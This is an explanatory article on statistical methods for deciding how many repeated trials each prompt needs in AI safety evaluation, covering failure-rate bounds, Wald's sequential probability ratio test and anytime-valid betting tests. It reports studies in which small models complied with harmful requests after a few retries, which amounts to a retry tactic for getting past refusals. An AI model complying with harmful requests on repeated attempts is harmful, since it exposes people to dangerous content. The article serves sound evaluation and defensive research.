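# How many repeated trials per prompt: sequential testing and adaptive allocation in AI safety evaluation

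## What repeated pass-fail trials on a prompt measure

Testers usually check the safety of a language model by sending it a set of prompts, such as requests for help with a crime, and having a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) label each response a pass or a fail. The same prompt can pass on one attempt and fail on the next, so the tester has to decide how many responses to collect for each prompt and when to stop. Two branches of statistics help with this decision. Sequential testing gives rules for deciding, as results come in, whether to collect another, and adaptive allocation assigns more trials to the prompts where further results matter most. Both start from the probability that one response to one prompt is a failure.

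### Why one prompt can pass and fail

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one according to the temperature setting. At temperature 1 the software draws at random using the model's probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token. A single early draw can determine the outcome, because a response that opens with an apology will probably go on to refuse. Tools add more variation, since a web search may return a different page on the second run, which may change everything the model does afterwards.

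Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the randomness, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to how servers group requests. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition can slightly change the sum. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size, which depends on the load, affects the order of addition. When two tokens are nearly tied for most likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines asked one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct texts, all with the same first 102 tokens. When it used software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

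Such differences can change whether a model refuses or complies, but they rarely did so in tests of three small models. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the models' responses to the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature 0. Automatic scoring found a changed safety label in 0.51% of cases, but a manual review of 63 candidates confirmed only 17 changes, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. On 55 candidate cases, ordinary serving software reproduced 22 label changes and the batch-invariant version reproduced none.

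A trial is one response sampled from the model on one prompt and labelled pass or fail. The prompt-level failure rate, θ (theta), is the probability that a trial on that prompt fails. If serving is fully deterministic at temperature 0, θ is either 0 or 1, and one trial is enough to determine which. Otherwise, θ can take any value from 0 to 1.

θ belongs to the whole set-up (the model, the prompt, the temperature, the tools, the serving software) and also to the definition of a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, scored the same responses from two open-weight models under several definitions. Counting only harmful content, Google's Gemma 3N E4B failed 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%. Adding evasive answers that never quite refuse raised the figures to 19.5% and 1.7%. Adding gibberish as well left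 Gemma at 19.5% and took GPT-OSS to 7.8%. Gemma therefore looks 4, 11 or 2.5 times worse, depending on a definition that someone chose before the first trial. Nor does a higher temperature always mean more failures: the rate for GPT-OSS fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

### Four quantities an evaluator may want

Each prompt in a set has its own θ, and there are several ways to summarize these values. The overall failure rate is their average. Multiplied by the number of queries, it gives the expected number of failures in use, provided that users send prompts in the same mix as the test. The number of prompts with θ above some limit is useful to a developer who has to repair them one by one. The highest θ matters when an attacker will use whichever prompt works best. The chance of at least one failure in N trials matters when users, or an automated agent, retry. For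 a single prompt with independent trials, that chance is 1 − (1 − θ)^N.

These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. One example has three prompts, a limit of 1%, and a user who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| θ on the three prompts | 2%, 2%, 2% | 0%, 0%, 9% |
| Overall failure rate | 2% | 3% |
| Prompts above the 1% limit | 3 | 1 |
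| Worst prompt | 2% | 9% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 trials | 87% | 33% |

Model A is better on the average and on the worst prompt, and worse on the other two measures. Model B does better in the last row because all its failures are on one prompt, which two users in three never send. With 10 attempts instead of 100, the figures in that row are 18% for model A and 20% for model B, and the order reverses. If model B's failure rate on that prompt were 5% instead of 9%, it would also have the better average, but its worst prompt would still be worse than model A's. Which model is safer therefore depends on the quantity the evaluator picks, which also determines where the trials should go. An average needs a few trials on many prompts, while a claim about the worst prompt needs many trials on the prompts suspected of high failure rates.

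Retrying a prompt takes an attacker little effort. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, drew 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from each of four models, and found at least one compliant response for 454 of the 3,504 pairs of prompt and model. For those 454 pairs, the median expected number of queries to the first compliance was 2, and 69% would comply within 5. These figures include only pairs that complied at least once in 20 responses, an observed rate of 5% or more, so they mostly exclude prompts that fail once in a thousand attempts. Estimating the chance of a failure over far more attempts than anyone has sampled is a separate problem.

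### The fixed-sample baseline

Suppose the evaluator fixes the number of trials n in advance and the trials are independent, with the same θ throughout. The number of failures X then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways of placing k failures among n trials. The natural estimate of θ is k/n. When k is 0 that estimate is 0, which nobody should believe, and the useful number is an upper bound.

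The exact bound, due to Clopper and Pearson, is the value U at which seeing k failures or fewer would have a probability of just 5%. Any θ above U would make the observed result more surprising than that, so the evaluator rules it out. With no failures, the probability of the result is (1 − U)^n, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms shows that U is roughly 3/n when U is small, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − U) is close to −U. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without a complication.

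| Trials, all passed | Exact 95% upper bound on θ | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a prompt that fails one time in four. One failure in 100 trials puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 4.7%. An evaluator who wants a bound below 1% needs 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one does.

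The 95% means that over many evaluations of fixed size, the bound falls below the true θ at most 5% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same bound to audit a detector of AI-written text, adds that the bound is neither a probability distribution for the true rate nor a forecast of zero future errors. Trials without a failure also can't establish that a model's failure rate is above zero, because the exact lower bound stays at zero until the first failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example in which one model, sampled at two temperatures, produced four harmful responses at one setting and none at the other, so the lower bound for the second setting was zero.

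The meaning of the bound depends on how the trials were distributed across prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to public collections of harmful prompts, with one response to each. Zero failures on 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the overall failure rate, and zero failures on 2,100 prompts, the largest collection the paper reviews, gives 0.14%. These bounds hold even though θ differs from prompt to prompt, because the chance of passing every prompt is the product of each prompt's 1 − θ, and that product is never larger than (1 − average θ)^n. But they give almost no information about any single prompt. If one of the 520 prompts fails half the time and the others never fail, the average failure rate is about 0.1%, well below the bound, and the bad prompt passes its only trial in about half of evaluations.

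### Two ways to be wrong

To turn a count of failures into a decision, the evaluator needs a failure-rate limit, the highest rate they will accept. The decision can then be wrong as a false clearance, which means declaring a prompt or model acceptable when its failure rate is above the limit, or as a false alarm, which means declaring it unacceptable when its rate is within the limit.

Suppose the limit on a prompt's failure rate θ is 1%, and a prompt is cleared only if it passes all 299 trials. A prompt with θ at or above 1% is then cleared less than 5% of the time, but the rule often raises false alarms by failing prompts that are below the limit. It fails a prompt with θ = 0.5% about 78% of the time, and one with θ = 0.1% about 26% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 trials keeps the same protection against false clearance and cuts the 26% to 8%, but takes 174 more trials. Running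 more trials and allowing more failures reduces false alarms further, and prompts close to the limit need the most extra trials.

The 5% also applies to each prompt separately. An evaluator who uses the 299-trial rule on 90 prompts, all exactly at the limit, would clear four or five of them on average.

Papers on AI evaluation use different names for these mistakes, and the difference can reverse the meaning of a guarantee. In statistics, a type I error means rejecting a true null hypothesis and a type II error means failing to reject a false one, so the labels depend on the choice of null hypothesis. In *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on evaluation with imperfect judges, the null hypothesis is that the model's risk is at or above the limit, so a type I error is a false clearance. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which concerns monitors that watch a response while the model writes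 it, presumes that the response is safe, so a type I error is a false alarm and a missed unsafe response is a type II error. A promise of "type I error below 5%" therefore protects the public by limiting false clearances under the first convention, but protects the developer by limiting false alarms under the second. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* avoids the ambiguity by using the term "false certification" for finding no harmful responses from a model whose true harm rate is above zero. It calculates that a 520-prompt collection would produce this result 59% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%.

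### What the repeated-sampling studies found

Safety benchmarks commonly draw one response per prompt, and two lines of work have measured what a single response misses. Larsen tested four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 491 prompts from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. Each model answered each prompt at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds, giving 20 responses per prompt from each model and 70,080 in all. A judge model labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one kind of label.

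That share rises with the number of trials, so it is not a fixed property of a model. A prompt with θ = 5% has a 23% chance of showing both outcomes within 5 trials and a 64% chance within 20. Instability also varied widely by type of request. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 89% of copyright requests fell below Larsen's stability threshold of 16 matching labels out of 20, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

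To find how many responses are enough, Larsen then drew some of Llama 3.1 8B's 20 responses to each prompt at random and compared their majority label with the majority label of all 20. One response agreed in 92.5% of cases, three in 95.1%, five in 96.3% and ten in 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed and the reference was the majority label across the five seeds, a single response agreed in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The paper recommends at least three responses per prompt, and more at higher temperatures.

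Those numbers measure how reliably a few trials match a prompt's majority label, which is much easier than establishing that its failure rate is below a limit. With two labels, the majority depends only on whether θ is above or below one half. Suppose the limit is 1% and a prompt has θ = 5%. Its majority label is almost certainly "refusal", a single trial agrees with that label 95% of the time, and the majority of three agrees 99.3% of the time. Three trials are excellent by this measure, yet they pass a prompt that produces harmful content in one of every 20 attempts. More trials make things worse in one respect, because the majority vote becomes even more likely to be "refusal" and the result doesn't show the failures. Bounding the same prompt's θ below 1% would take at least 299 trials, and three trials without a failure can't rule out a rate of 63%.

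The design also inflates the agreement figures in two ways. The small sample comes from the same 20 responses that define the right answer, so agreement necessarily reaches 100% at 20. And 68% of the prompts got the same label all 20 times, which guarantees agreement on them. On the other 32%, a single response differs from the majority label about 23% of the time.

Broadwater used fewer prompts but sampled each one more times. The 90 prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark built on risk categories in regulations and company policies. Broadwater drew 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8 from each of four models. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports a calibration run on Gemma alone, with 100 responses per prompt at every temperature. The failure rate in that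 run was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

Broadwater's main comparison is between a conventional score from three responses per prompt and the failure rate from 100. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma had nearly the same score, 0.989 and 0.978, but their failure rates under the broadest definition were 7.8% and 19.5%. Broadwater takes this as evidence that shallow testing hides failures. But the number of trials cannot explain the gap by itself, because three trials per prompt estimate the same average as 100 on the same prompts at the same temperature, just with more noise. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since an evasive answer loses half a point on the conventional scale and counts as a whole failure in the rate. Applying the conventional scale to the 100-response data gives scores of about 0.92 and 0.88, which are still too far from the published ones for chance to be a good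 explanation. Broadwater's companion paper also reports an average failure rate of 14.4% across the four models from three responses per prompt, so the failures were already visible at that depth, and the conventional score hid most of them.

Extra trials provide more information about individual prompts. In the companion paper, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures in three responses. A prompt with a failure probability of θ = 2% has a 94% chance of showing no failures in three trials, but only a 13% chance in 100, so many prompts that show no failures at first will show some with more trials. Broadwater found that the share of failure-free prompts was lower under repeated sampling for all four models.

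At the prices in the study, generating and judging 50 responses to each of 225 prompts cost about $0.95 per model. At that rate, applying the 299-trial rule to 90 prompts would cost a little over $2, so for short replies from small models an evaluator can choose a large, fixed number of trials per prompt. Long agent tasks, human judges and failure-rate limits well below 1% cost more, which makes it more tempting to stop early.

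Broadwater suggests saving trials by sampling a prompt only until the estimate settles, which took about 20 to 50 responses in the study. This is risky for rare failures. After 50 trials without a failure, the estimate looks settled at zero, but the data are still compatible with a failure rate of 5.8% at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the evaluator chose 50 trials beforehand. If the stopping point depends on the results, the fixed-sample bound no longer guarantees 95% coverage, and the evaluator needs a method that accounts for the stopping rule.

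## The sequential probability ratio test for a failure-rate limit

To stop early and still control both kinds of error, an evaluator has to fix the stopping rule before the first trial. The classic rule, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), came out of weapons testing in the Second World War. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) recounts that testing new ordnance could take thousands of rounds, and that a general remarked that an experienced observer could often tell much sooner if the ordnance was far better or worse than hoped. Two members of Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman, took the problem to their colleague Abraham Wald, who devised the SPRT in 1943 and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

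### The running sum and its two boundaries

The test compares two specific values of a prompt's failure rate θ. The evaluator would accept the lower rate, p0, and wants to catch the higher rate, p1. The evaluator also chooses α, the chance of a false alarm when θ = p0, and β, the chance of a false clearance when θ = p1. For example, p0 could be 1% and p1 5%, with α and β both set to 5%.

Each trial is evidence for one hypothesis or the other. A failure is five times as likely at 5% as at 1%, while a pass is slightly less likely (0.95 against 0.99). Multiplying these ratios over all the trials gives the likelihood ratio of the whole run, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. After n trials with k failures, the sum is

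S = k ln(p1/p0) + (n − k) ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

In the example, a failure adds ln 5 = 1.609 and a pass subtracts 0.0412, so one failure cancels 39 passes. The evaluator flags the prompt as soon as S reaches the upper boundary, clears it as soon as S reaches the lower one, and otherwise runs another trial. Wald's boundaries are

upper = ln((1 − β)/α), lower = ln(β/(1 − α)).

With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds on the log-likelihood ratio are plus and minus ln 19, or 2.944. The rule reduces to a short table, so nobody needs to compute logarithms during the evaluation.

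| Failures so far | Flag if the latest failure came by trial | Clear on reaching trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |

The test clears a prompt after 72 passes with no failures and flags it if two failures occur within the first eight trials. Each additional failure adds 40 trials to both limits.

The fixed-sample bound requires 59 straight passes to put θ below 5%. The SPRT requires 13 more because it can also clear a prompt that has failed one or more times, and the combined probability of all the ways to falsely clear a prompt must stay within the same 5%. A prompt with θ = 5% has a 2.5% chance of clearing at trial 72 with no failures, a 1.2% chance of clearing at trial 112 after one failure, and a 0.6% chance at trial 152 after two.

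### Why the boundaries control the errors

Consider all the runs that end in a flag. When such a run stops, its likelihood ratio is at least 19, so that exact sequence of passes and failures is at least 19 times as probable at θ = 5% as at θ = 1%. Adding up over all these runs gives

P(flag at 1%) ≤ P(flag at 5%) / 19,

and the same argument for the runs that end in clearance gives

P(clear at 5%) ≤ P(clear at 1%) / 19.

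If the sum always landed exactly on a boundary, both inequalities would be equalities, and their only solution would be 5% for each error. The argument also depends on every run ending eventually. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), MIT lecture notes, proves this by showing that the chance of a run lasting more than n trials shrinks at least geometrically as n grows.

The sum usually jumps a little past the boundary, so the equalities become inequalities again, under which either error rate can be as high as 1/19, or 5.3%, but their sum can't exceed 10%. An evaluator who wants a strict 5% limit on each can set the boundaries at plus and minus ln 20, which raises the requirement for a clean prompt from 72 passes to 73.

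The argument holds no matter which trial the run stops at. An evaluator who sends trials in parallel batches can therefore check the sum only at the end of each batch and keep the same bounds, but this takes some extra trials.

### The expected number of trials

The length of a run is random, but Wald's identity gives its average: the expected final sum equals the expected number of trials times the expected change per trial. The identity holds because the decision to run trial 50, for example, depends only on the first 49 results, so the fiftieth result has the same average as any other.

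At θ = 1%, the sum changes by an average of 0.01 × 1.609 − 0.99 × 0.0412 = −0.0247 per trial. If we ignore overshoot, the final sum is −2.944 with probability 95% and +2.944 with probability 5%, an average of −2.650. Dividing this average by the average change per trial gives an average test length of about 107 trials. At θ = 5%, the average change is +0.0413 and the average final sum is +2.650, which gives about 64 trials.

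The average change per trial is a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

kl(p, q) is the average evidence per trial against rate q when the true rate is p. In the example, kl(1%, 5%) = 0.0247 and kl(5%, 1%) = 0.0413. Clearing a good prompt takes longer than flagging a bad one because each pass gives little evidence about which rate is true.

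The smallest fixed-size test with both errors at 5% or less takes 181 trials and clears the prompt if at most four fail. Allowing three failures in 153 trials also keeps false clearances at 5% or less, but it raises false alarms to about 7%. By Wald's formula, the SPRT saves on average about 41% of the 181 trials when θ = 1% and 65% when θ = 5%. The second figure somewhat overstates the SPRT's advantage, because a fixed test can stop once the prompt has failed it. Stopping the 181-trial test at the fifth failure reduces it to about 98 trials on average when θ = 5%.

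### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald also showed that the averages of 107 and 64 are close to a floor for every possible test. In the form that *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives for pass-fail data, any test with error rates α and β needs on average at least

[(1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) + α ln(α/(1 − β))] / kl(p0, p1)

trials when θ = p0, and a matching expression gives the floor at p1. With both errors at 5%, the two floors are 107 and 64, the same as Wald's estimates for the SPRT, because both calculations leave out overshoot.

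Wald's first argument for the SPRT's efficiency ignored overshoot, as *Testing randomness* (2019) points out. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) later gave the complete proof of optimality. If another test of the same two hypotheses has error probabilities that are both no larger than those of the SPRT, its expected number of trials is at least as large under both hypotheses. The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong", since one might have expected to save trials at one rate by using more at the other.

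The proof assigns a loss to each trial and each kind of error, then finds the policy with the lowest expected total loss. That policy continues only while the odds between the hypotheses lie inside a fixed interval, which makes it an SPRT. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, give a more elementary argument for a coin whose chance of heads is either slightly above one half or below it by the same amount. They represent any stopping policy as a colouring of a grid of (heads, tails) counts, then change it square by square until it becomes the rule "stop when heads and tails differ by c". These changes raise the expected loss by at most an arbitrarily small amount.

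The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and share one distribution, which is one of two that the tester knows in advance (Skibinsky, 1963, *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*). For an evaluator, this means that θ stays the same throughout the run and equals exactly 1% or exactly 5%. Without conditional independence, a test with two fixed thresholds is generally no longer optimal, according to *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026), and trials that share a hidden state can also break the error guarantees. The theorem concerns only the average number of trials, so it doesn't limit the length of a particular run, and it doesn't cover a prompt whose θ is neither p0 nor p1.

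### Overshoot

Overshoot is the distance by which the sum passes a boundary at the last trial. In the example, a pass moves the sum by only 0.04, so the sum for a cleared prompt ends almost exactly at the lower boundary. A failure moves it by 1.6, more than half the distance from zero to the upper boundary, so the sum for a flagged prompt often ends well past that boundary.

The steps are simple enough to solve the example exactly. The false-clearance rate at θ = 5% is 5.0%, as intended, but the false-alarm rate at θ = 1% is only 2.9%. The average number of trials is 113 at 1% and 79 at 5%, compared with 107 and 64 from the formula. The evaluator therefore gets fewer false alarms than requested but needs extra trials, mostly on bad prompts. Recalculating Wald's floor with the actual error rates gives 112 and 77, which closes most of the gap.

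An evaluator who would rather run fewer trials can lower the upper boundary until the exact false-alarm rate is 5%. For pass-fail data, this needs no approximation. Pabbaraju and colleagues credit the statistician Meyer Girshick with showing in 1946 how to find exact settings by solving a system of linear equations, which a modern computer can do easily.

### Prompts between the two hypotheses

Real prompts seldom have a θ of exactly 1% or 5%. When θ is below 1% or above 5%, errors are rarer and runs are shorter than at those two values. Between them, the test does not guarantee an error rate. The average change per trial is zero when θ × 1.609 = (1 − θ) × 0.0412, which gives θ = 2.5%. At that rate the sum has no tendency to rise or fall, so it reaches a boundary only by chance.

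| True θ | Chance that the prompt clears | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 75 |
| 0.5% | 99.7% | 89 |
| 1% | 97% | 113 |
| 2% | 74% | 156 |
| 2.5% | 54% | 158 |
| 3% | 36% | 145 |
| 5% | 5% | 79 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 30 |

The evaluator therefore spends the most trials on the prompts whose verdicts are least reliable. Similarly, *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, notes that sequential stopping saves little when two models are close in performance, and that comparing them may need almost the full benchmark.

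The table also shows that a prompt that fails 2% of the time clears in about three evaluations out of four. Clearing this test is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 5% but poor evidence for a rate below 1%. An evaluator whose limit is 1%, and who wants few false clearances just above it, has to set p1 to 1% and choose a smaller p0.

The SPRT may not be the best choice if many prompts are likely to have failure rates between p0 and p1. A different test minimizes the expected number of trials at some third rate while keeping the same error limits at p0 and p1. *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) calls finding this test the modified Kiefer–Weiss problem. Evaluators who don't want to commit to two exact rates can use tests for composite hypotheses, which cover ranges of θ.

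### Setting a maximum number of trials

The SPRT is certain to end eventually but has no fixed maximum length, so most evaluators will want a cap. With a cap of 200 trials, the example test ends without a decision on 7% of prompts with θ = 1%, 25% of those with θ = 2.5%, and 5% of those with θ = 5%. How evaluators treat these undecided prompts determines which error guarantee still holds.

| Treatment of prompts undecided at trial 200 | False alarms at 1% | False clearances at 5% |
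|---|---|---|
| Flag them all | 9.7% | 4.6% |
| Clear them all | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| Flag if the sum is above zero, otherwise clear | 5.2% | 5.5% |

If a run reaches the cap of 200 trials without a decision, flagging the prompt is the cautious option, since it keeps false clearances below 5% and only sends more good prompts for review. Deciding by the sign of the sum raises false alarms from 2.9% without a cap to 5.2%, but both error rates stay close to the 5% target, so a cap of 200 is reasonable here. Reporting the prompt as undecided is often the most accurate option, because a run that reaches the cap is more likely to come from a prompt in the middle of the range than from one at either end. Clearing every undecided prompt is dangerous because it doubles the false-clearance rate, and an evaluator who is short of budget may be tempted to do it.

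### Why small limits stay expensive

The test needs more trials when p0 and p1 are closer together or smaller. With p0 at 1%, lowering p1 from 5% to 2% raises the average number of trials, by Wald's formula, from 107 to about 850 if the true failure rate is p0, and from 64 to about 680 if it is p1. Dividing the original rates of 1% and 5% by 100 multiplies the number of trials by roughly 100. At these rates of 0.01% and 0.05%, the test averages about 11,000 trials if the true rate is p0 and 6,500 if it is p1, and a prompt that never fails needs about 7,360 trials.

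An evaluator could set p0 = 0.1% and p1 = 1% to test the 1% limit from the earlier fixed-sample examples. A prompt with no failures then clears after 326 trials. Wald's formula gives an average of about 393 trials when θ is 0.1% and 188 when θ is 1%. The smallest fixed-size test that keeps both error rates within 5% takes 628 trials and allows two failures. The 299-trial rule is shorter, but it rejects 26% of prompts whose θ is 0.1%.

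Any stopping rule would need most of these trials. If a rule clears a prompt after n straight passes, it clears a prompt with failure rate p1 with probability at least (1 − p1)^n. By the rule of three, keeping this probability below 5% requires n to be at least about 3/p1. Sequential testing saves trials by flagging bad prompts early and avoiding the long fixed tests that allow a few failures. On a prompt that never fails, it needs at least as many trials as the simplest fixed test, which allows no failures.

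### Uses with language models

The SPRT applies most directly to agents whose runs pass or fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses it to check whether an agent has become less reliable after a change to its prompt, tools or model, and reports 78% fewer trials across three scenarios. In the paper's worked example, the acceptable pass rate is 90%, the unacceptable one is 80%, and the error limits are 5% for a false alarm and 10% for a missed decline. The paper states averages of 52 and 34 trials at the two rates, but its own formulas give about 54 at both, roughly half of what a fixed test needs. The reduction in trials can be larger for very reliable agents, but would be much smaller for an agent whose pass rate is near 85%. An agent that never fails passes this test in 20 trials, about 80% fewer than a fixed test of 100.

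*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses the test to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers to a hard question. A common way to improve accuracy on such questions is to sample 40 or more answers and take the most frequent one. *CONSOL* stops sampling once an SPRT indicates that the model is more likely to give the leading answer than the runner-up. Compared with a fixed 40 samples, this cut token use by 64% to 89% on three sets of mathematics and science questions. Accuracy ranged from 1.5 percentage points lower to 10 points higher.

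The savings come without the SPRT's usual guarantees. The test's two hypotheses are that the leading answer gets 50% or 50.01% of the votes for the top two answers. With both error rates at 5%, telling these apart would take about 130 million samples per question. The paper instead sets β, the chance of missing a true leader, to almost 95%, on the grounds that questions without a dominant answer are usually ones the model gets wrong anyway. This puts the upper boundary at 0.00048, and each vote moves the sum by 0.0002, so the rule stops when one answer leads the next by three votes. Two equally common answers will almost always produce such a lead by chance if sampling continues, so the nominal 5% limit on false leaders doesn't hold either. Stopping at a lead of three is a sensible way to find a majority answer with few samples, but it offers no protection against rare failures.

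In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) shows that the same test saved money on one benchmark and wasted it on another. In a multi-agent debate, models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Morandi used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as debaters, and Claude also judged their agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 after each round. The SPRT added up evidence from these scores, with both error limits at 5% and a cap of eight rounds. Because the scores were not pass or fail, the test needed two probability curves, one for debates heading to a correct answer and one for those heading to a wrong answer. Morandi fitted both curves for each benchmark on 40 separate questions.

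| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per question, five fixed rounds | 15 | 15 |
| Model calls per question, SPRT | 4.1 | 32 |
| Accuracy, five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy, SPRT | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy, one vote without debate (3 calls) | 99.0% | 94.4% |

On GSM8K, the test usually stopped after one round and cut the number of calls by a factor of 3.7. On MMLU, it ran to the cap on 99.5% of questions and made 2.1 times as many calls as the fixed debate. The MMLU debaters nearly always converged and received a high agreement score, whether or not their answer was right. The average score was 0.93 for correct answers and 0.95 for wrong ones, and the KL divergence between the two score distributions was close to zero. Each round therefore added almost no evidence, and the sum rarely reached a boundary before the cap.

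With around 200 questions per benchmark, none of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The GSM8K saving is also measured against an unnecessary debate, since a single vote among the three models was as accurate and needed only three calls.

Morandi also compared Wald's formula with a simulation in which the curves were well separated. The formula predicted averages of 1.33 and 1.44 rounds under the two hypotheses, but the simulation gave 2.34 and 2.41. When one observation can move the sum most of the way to a boundary, overshoot is large and the formula greatly underestimates the average number of rounds.

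A pass-fail SPRT needs no fitted curves, because p0 and p1 determine both likelihoods. Morandi's version depends on the calibration data, which probably included very few wrong answers. At the accuracies in the main experiment, 40 questions would contain, on average, two or three wrong answers on MMLU and fewer than one on GSM8K.

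## Checking the results after every trial

An evaluator can check an SPRT after every trial, but has to choose two failure rates and both boundaries beforehand. Checking the ordinary 95% upper bound on θ after each trial and stopping once it falls below the limit is simpler, but produces far more than 5% false clearances. A test built as a series of bets keeps false clearances at 5% or less, however often the evaluator checks.

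### How repeated checks raise the error rate

Suppose the limit is 5% and a prompt's θ is slightly above it, so clearing the prompt would be a mistake. The ordinary upper bound falls below 5% after 59 trials with no failures, 93 with one, 124 with two, and so on. An evaluator who picks one of these trial counts in advance clears the prompt at most 5% of the time.

An evaluator who checks after every trial gets each of these chances in turn. The prompt clears at trial 59 with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. If the first 59 trials include exactly one failure, the prompt still clears at trial 93 as long as no second failure occurs, which adds 59 × 0.05 × 0.95^92, or 2.6%. The later chances are smaller, but together they add meaningfully to the total probability of clearing.

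| Trial | Failures allowed | Chance of clearing at this trial | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| 208 | 5 | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| 234 | 6 | 0.8% | 13.5% |
| 260 | 7 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

By trial 260 the error rate is nearly three times the nominal 5%. With an unlimited budget it would reach 100%, because the observed rate would eventually fall, by chance, far enough below the true rate to cause an error. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, call checking after every trial "peeking". The bound is correct, but its guarantee holds only at a number of trials chosen in advance, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

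### A bet against the limit

The fix starts with an imaginary bettor who has one unit of money and bets against the claim that θ is at least 5%. The bettor backs a lower rate, q, such as 1%. With q = 1%, each pass multiplies the bettor's wealth by (1 − q)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by q/0.05 = 0.2. These are the SPRT's likelihood ratios, inverted so that passes increase the bettor's wealth.

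If θ is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If θ is 10%, the average is 0.958, so the bettor loses on average. For every θ at or above 5%, the average is at most 1, so the bettor's expected wealth after the next trial is never more than their present wealth. A process with this property is called a supermartingale. This holds even if the bettor changes q between trials, as long as they choose each q before seeing the next result.

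An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the tested hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time. One example is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys the methods statisticians have built on e-processes.

The guarantee comes from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the claim is true, the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. To see why, suppose the bettor quits as soon as wealth reaches 20. No quitting rule can raise expected wealth above 1 when the odds are fair or unfavourable. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, those runs alone would bring expected wealth above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible.

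The evaluator can therefore check the wealth as often as they like and clear the prompt when it reaches 20. The chance of a false clearance is at most 5% for every θ at or above the limit, and the evaluator doesn't need to choose the number of trials in advance. For a different error rate α, the threshold is 1/α.

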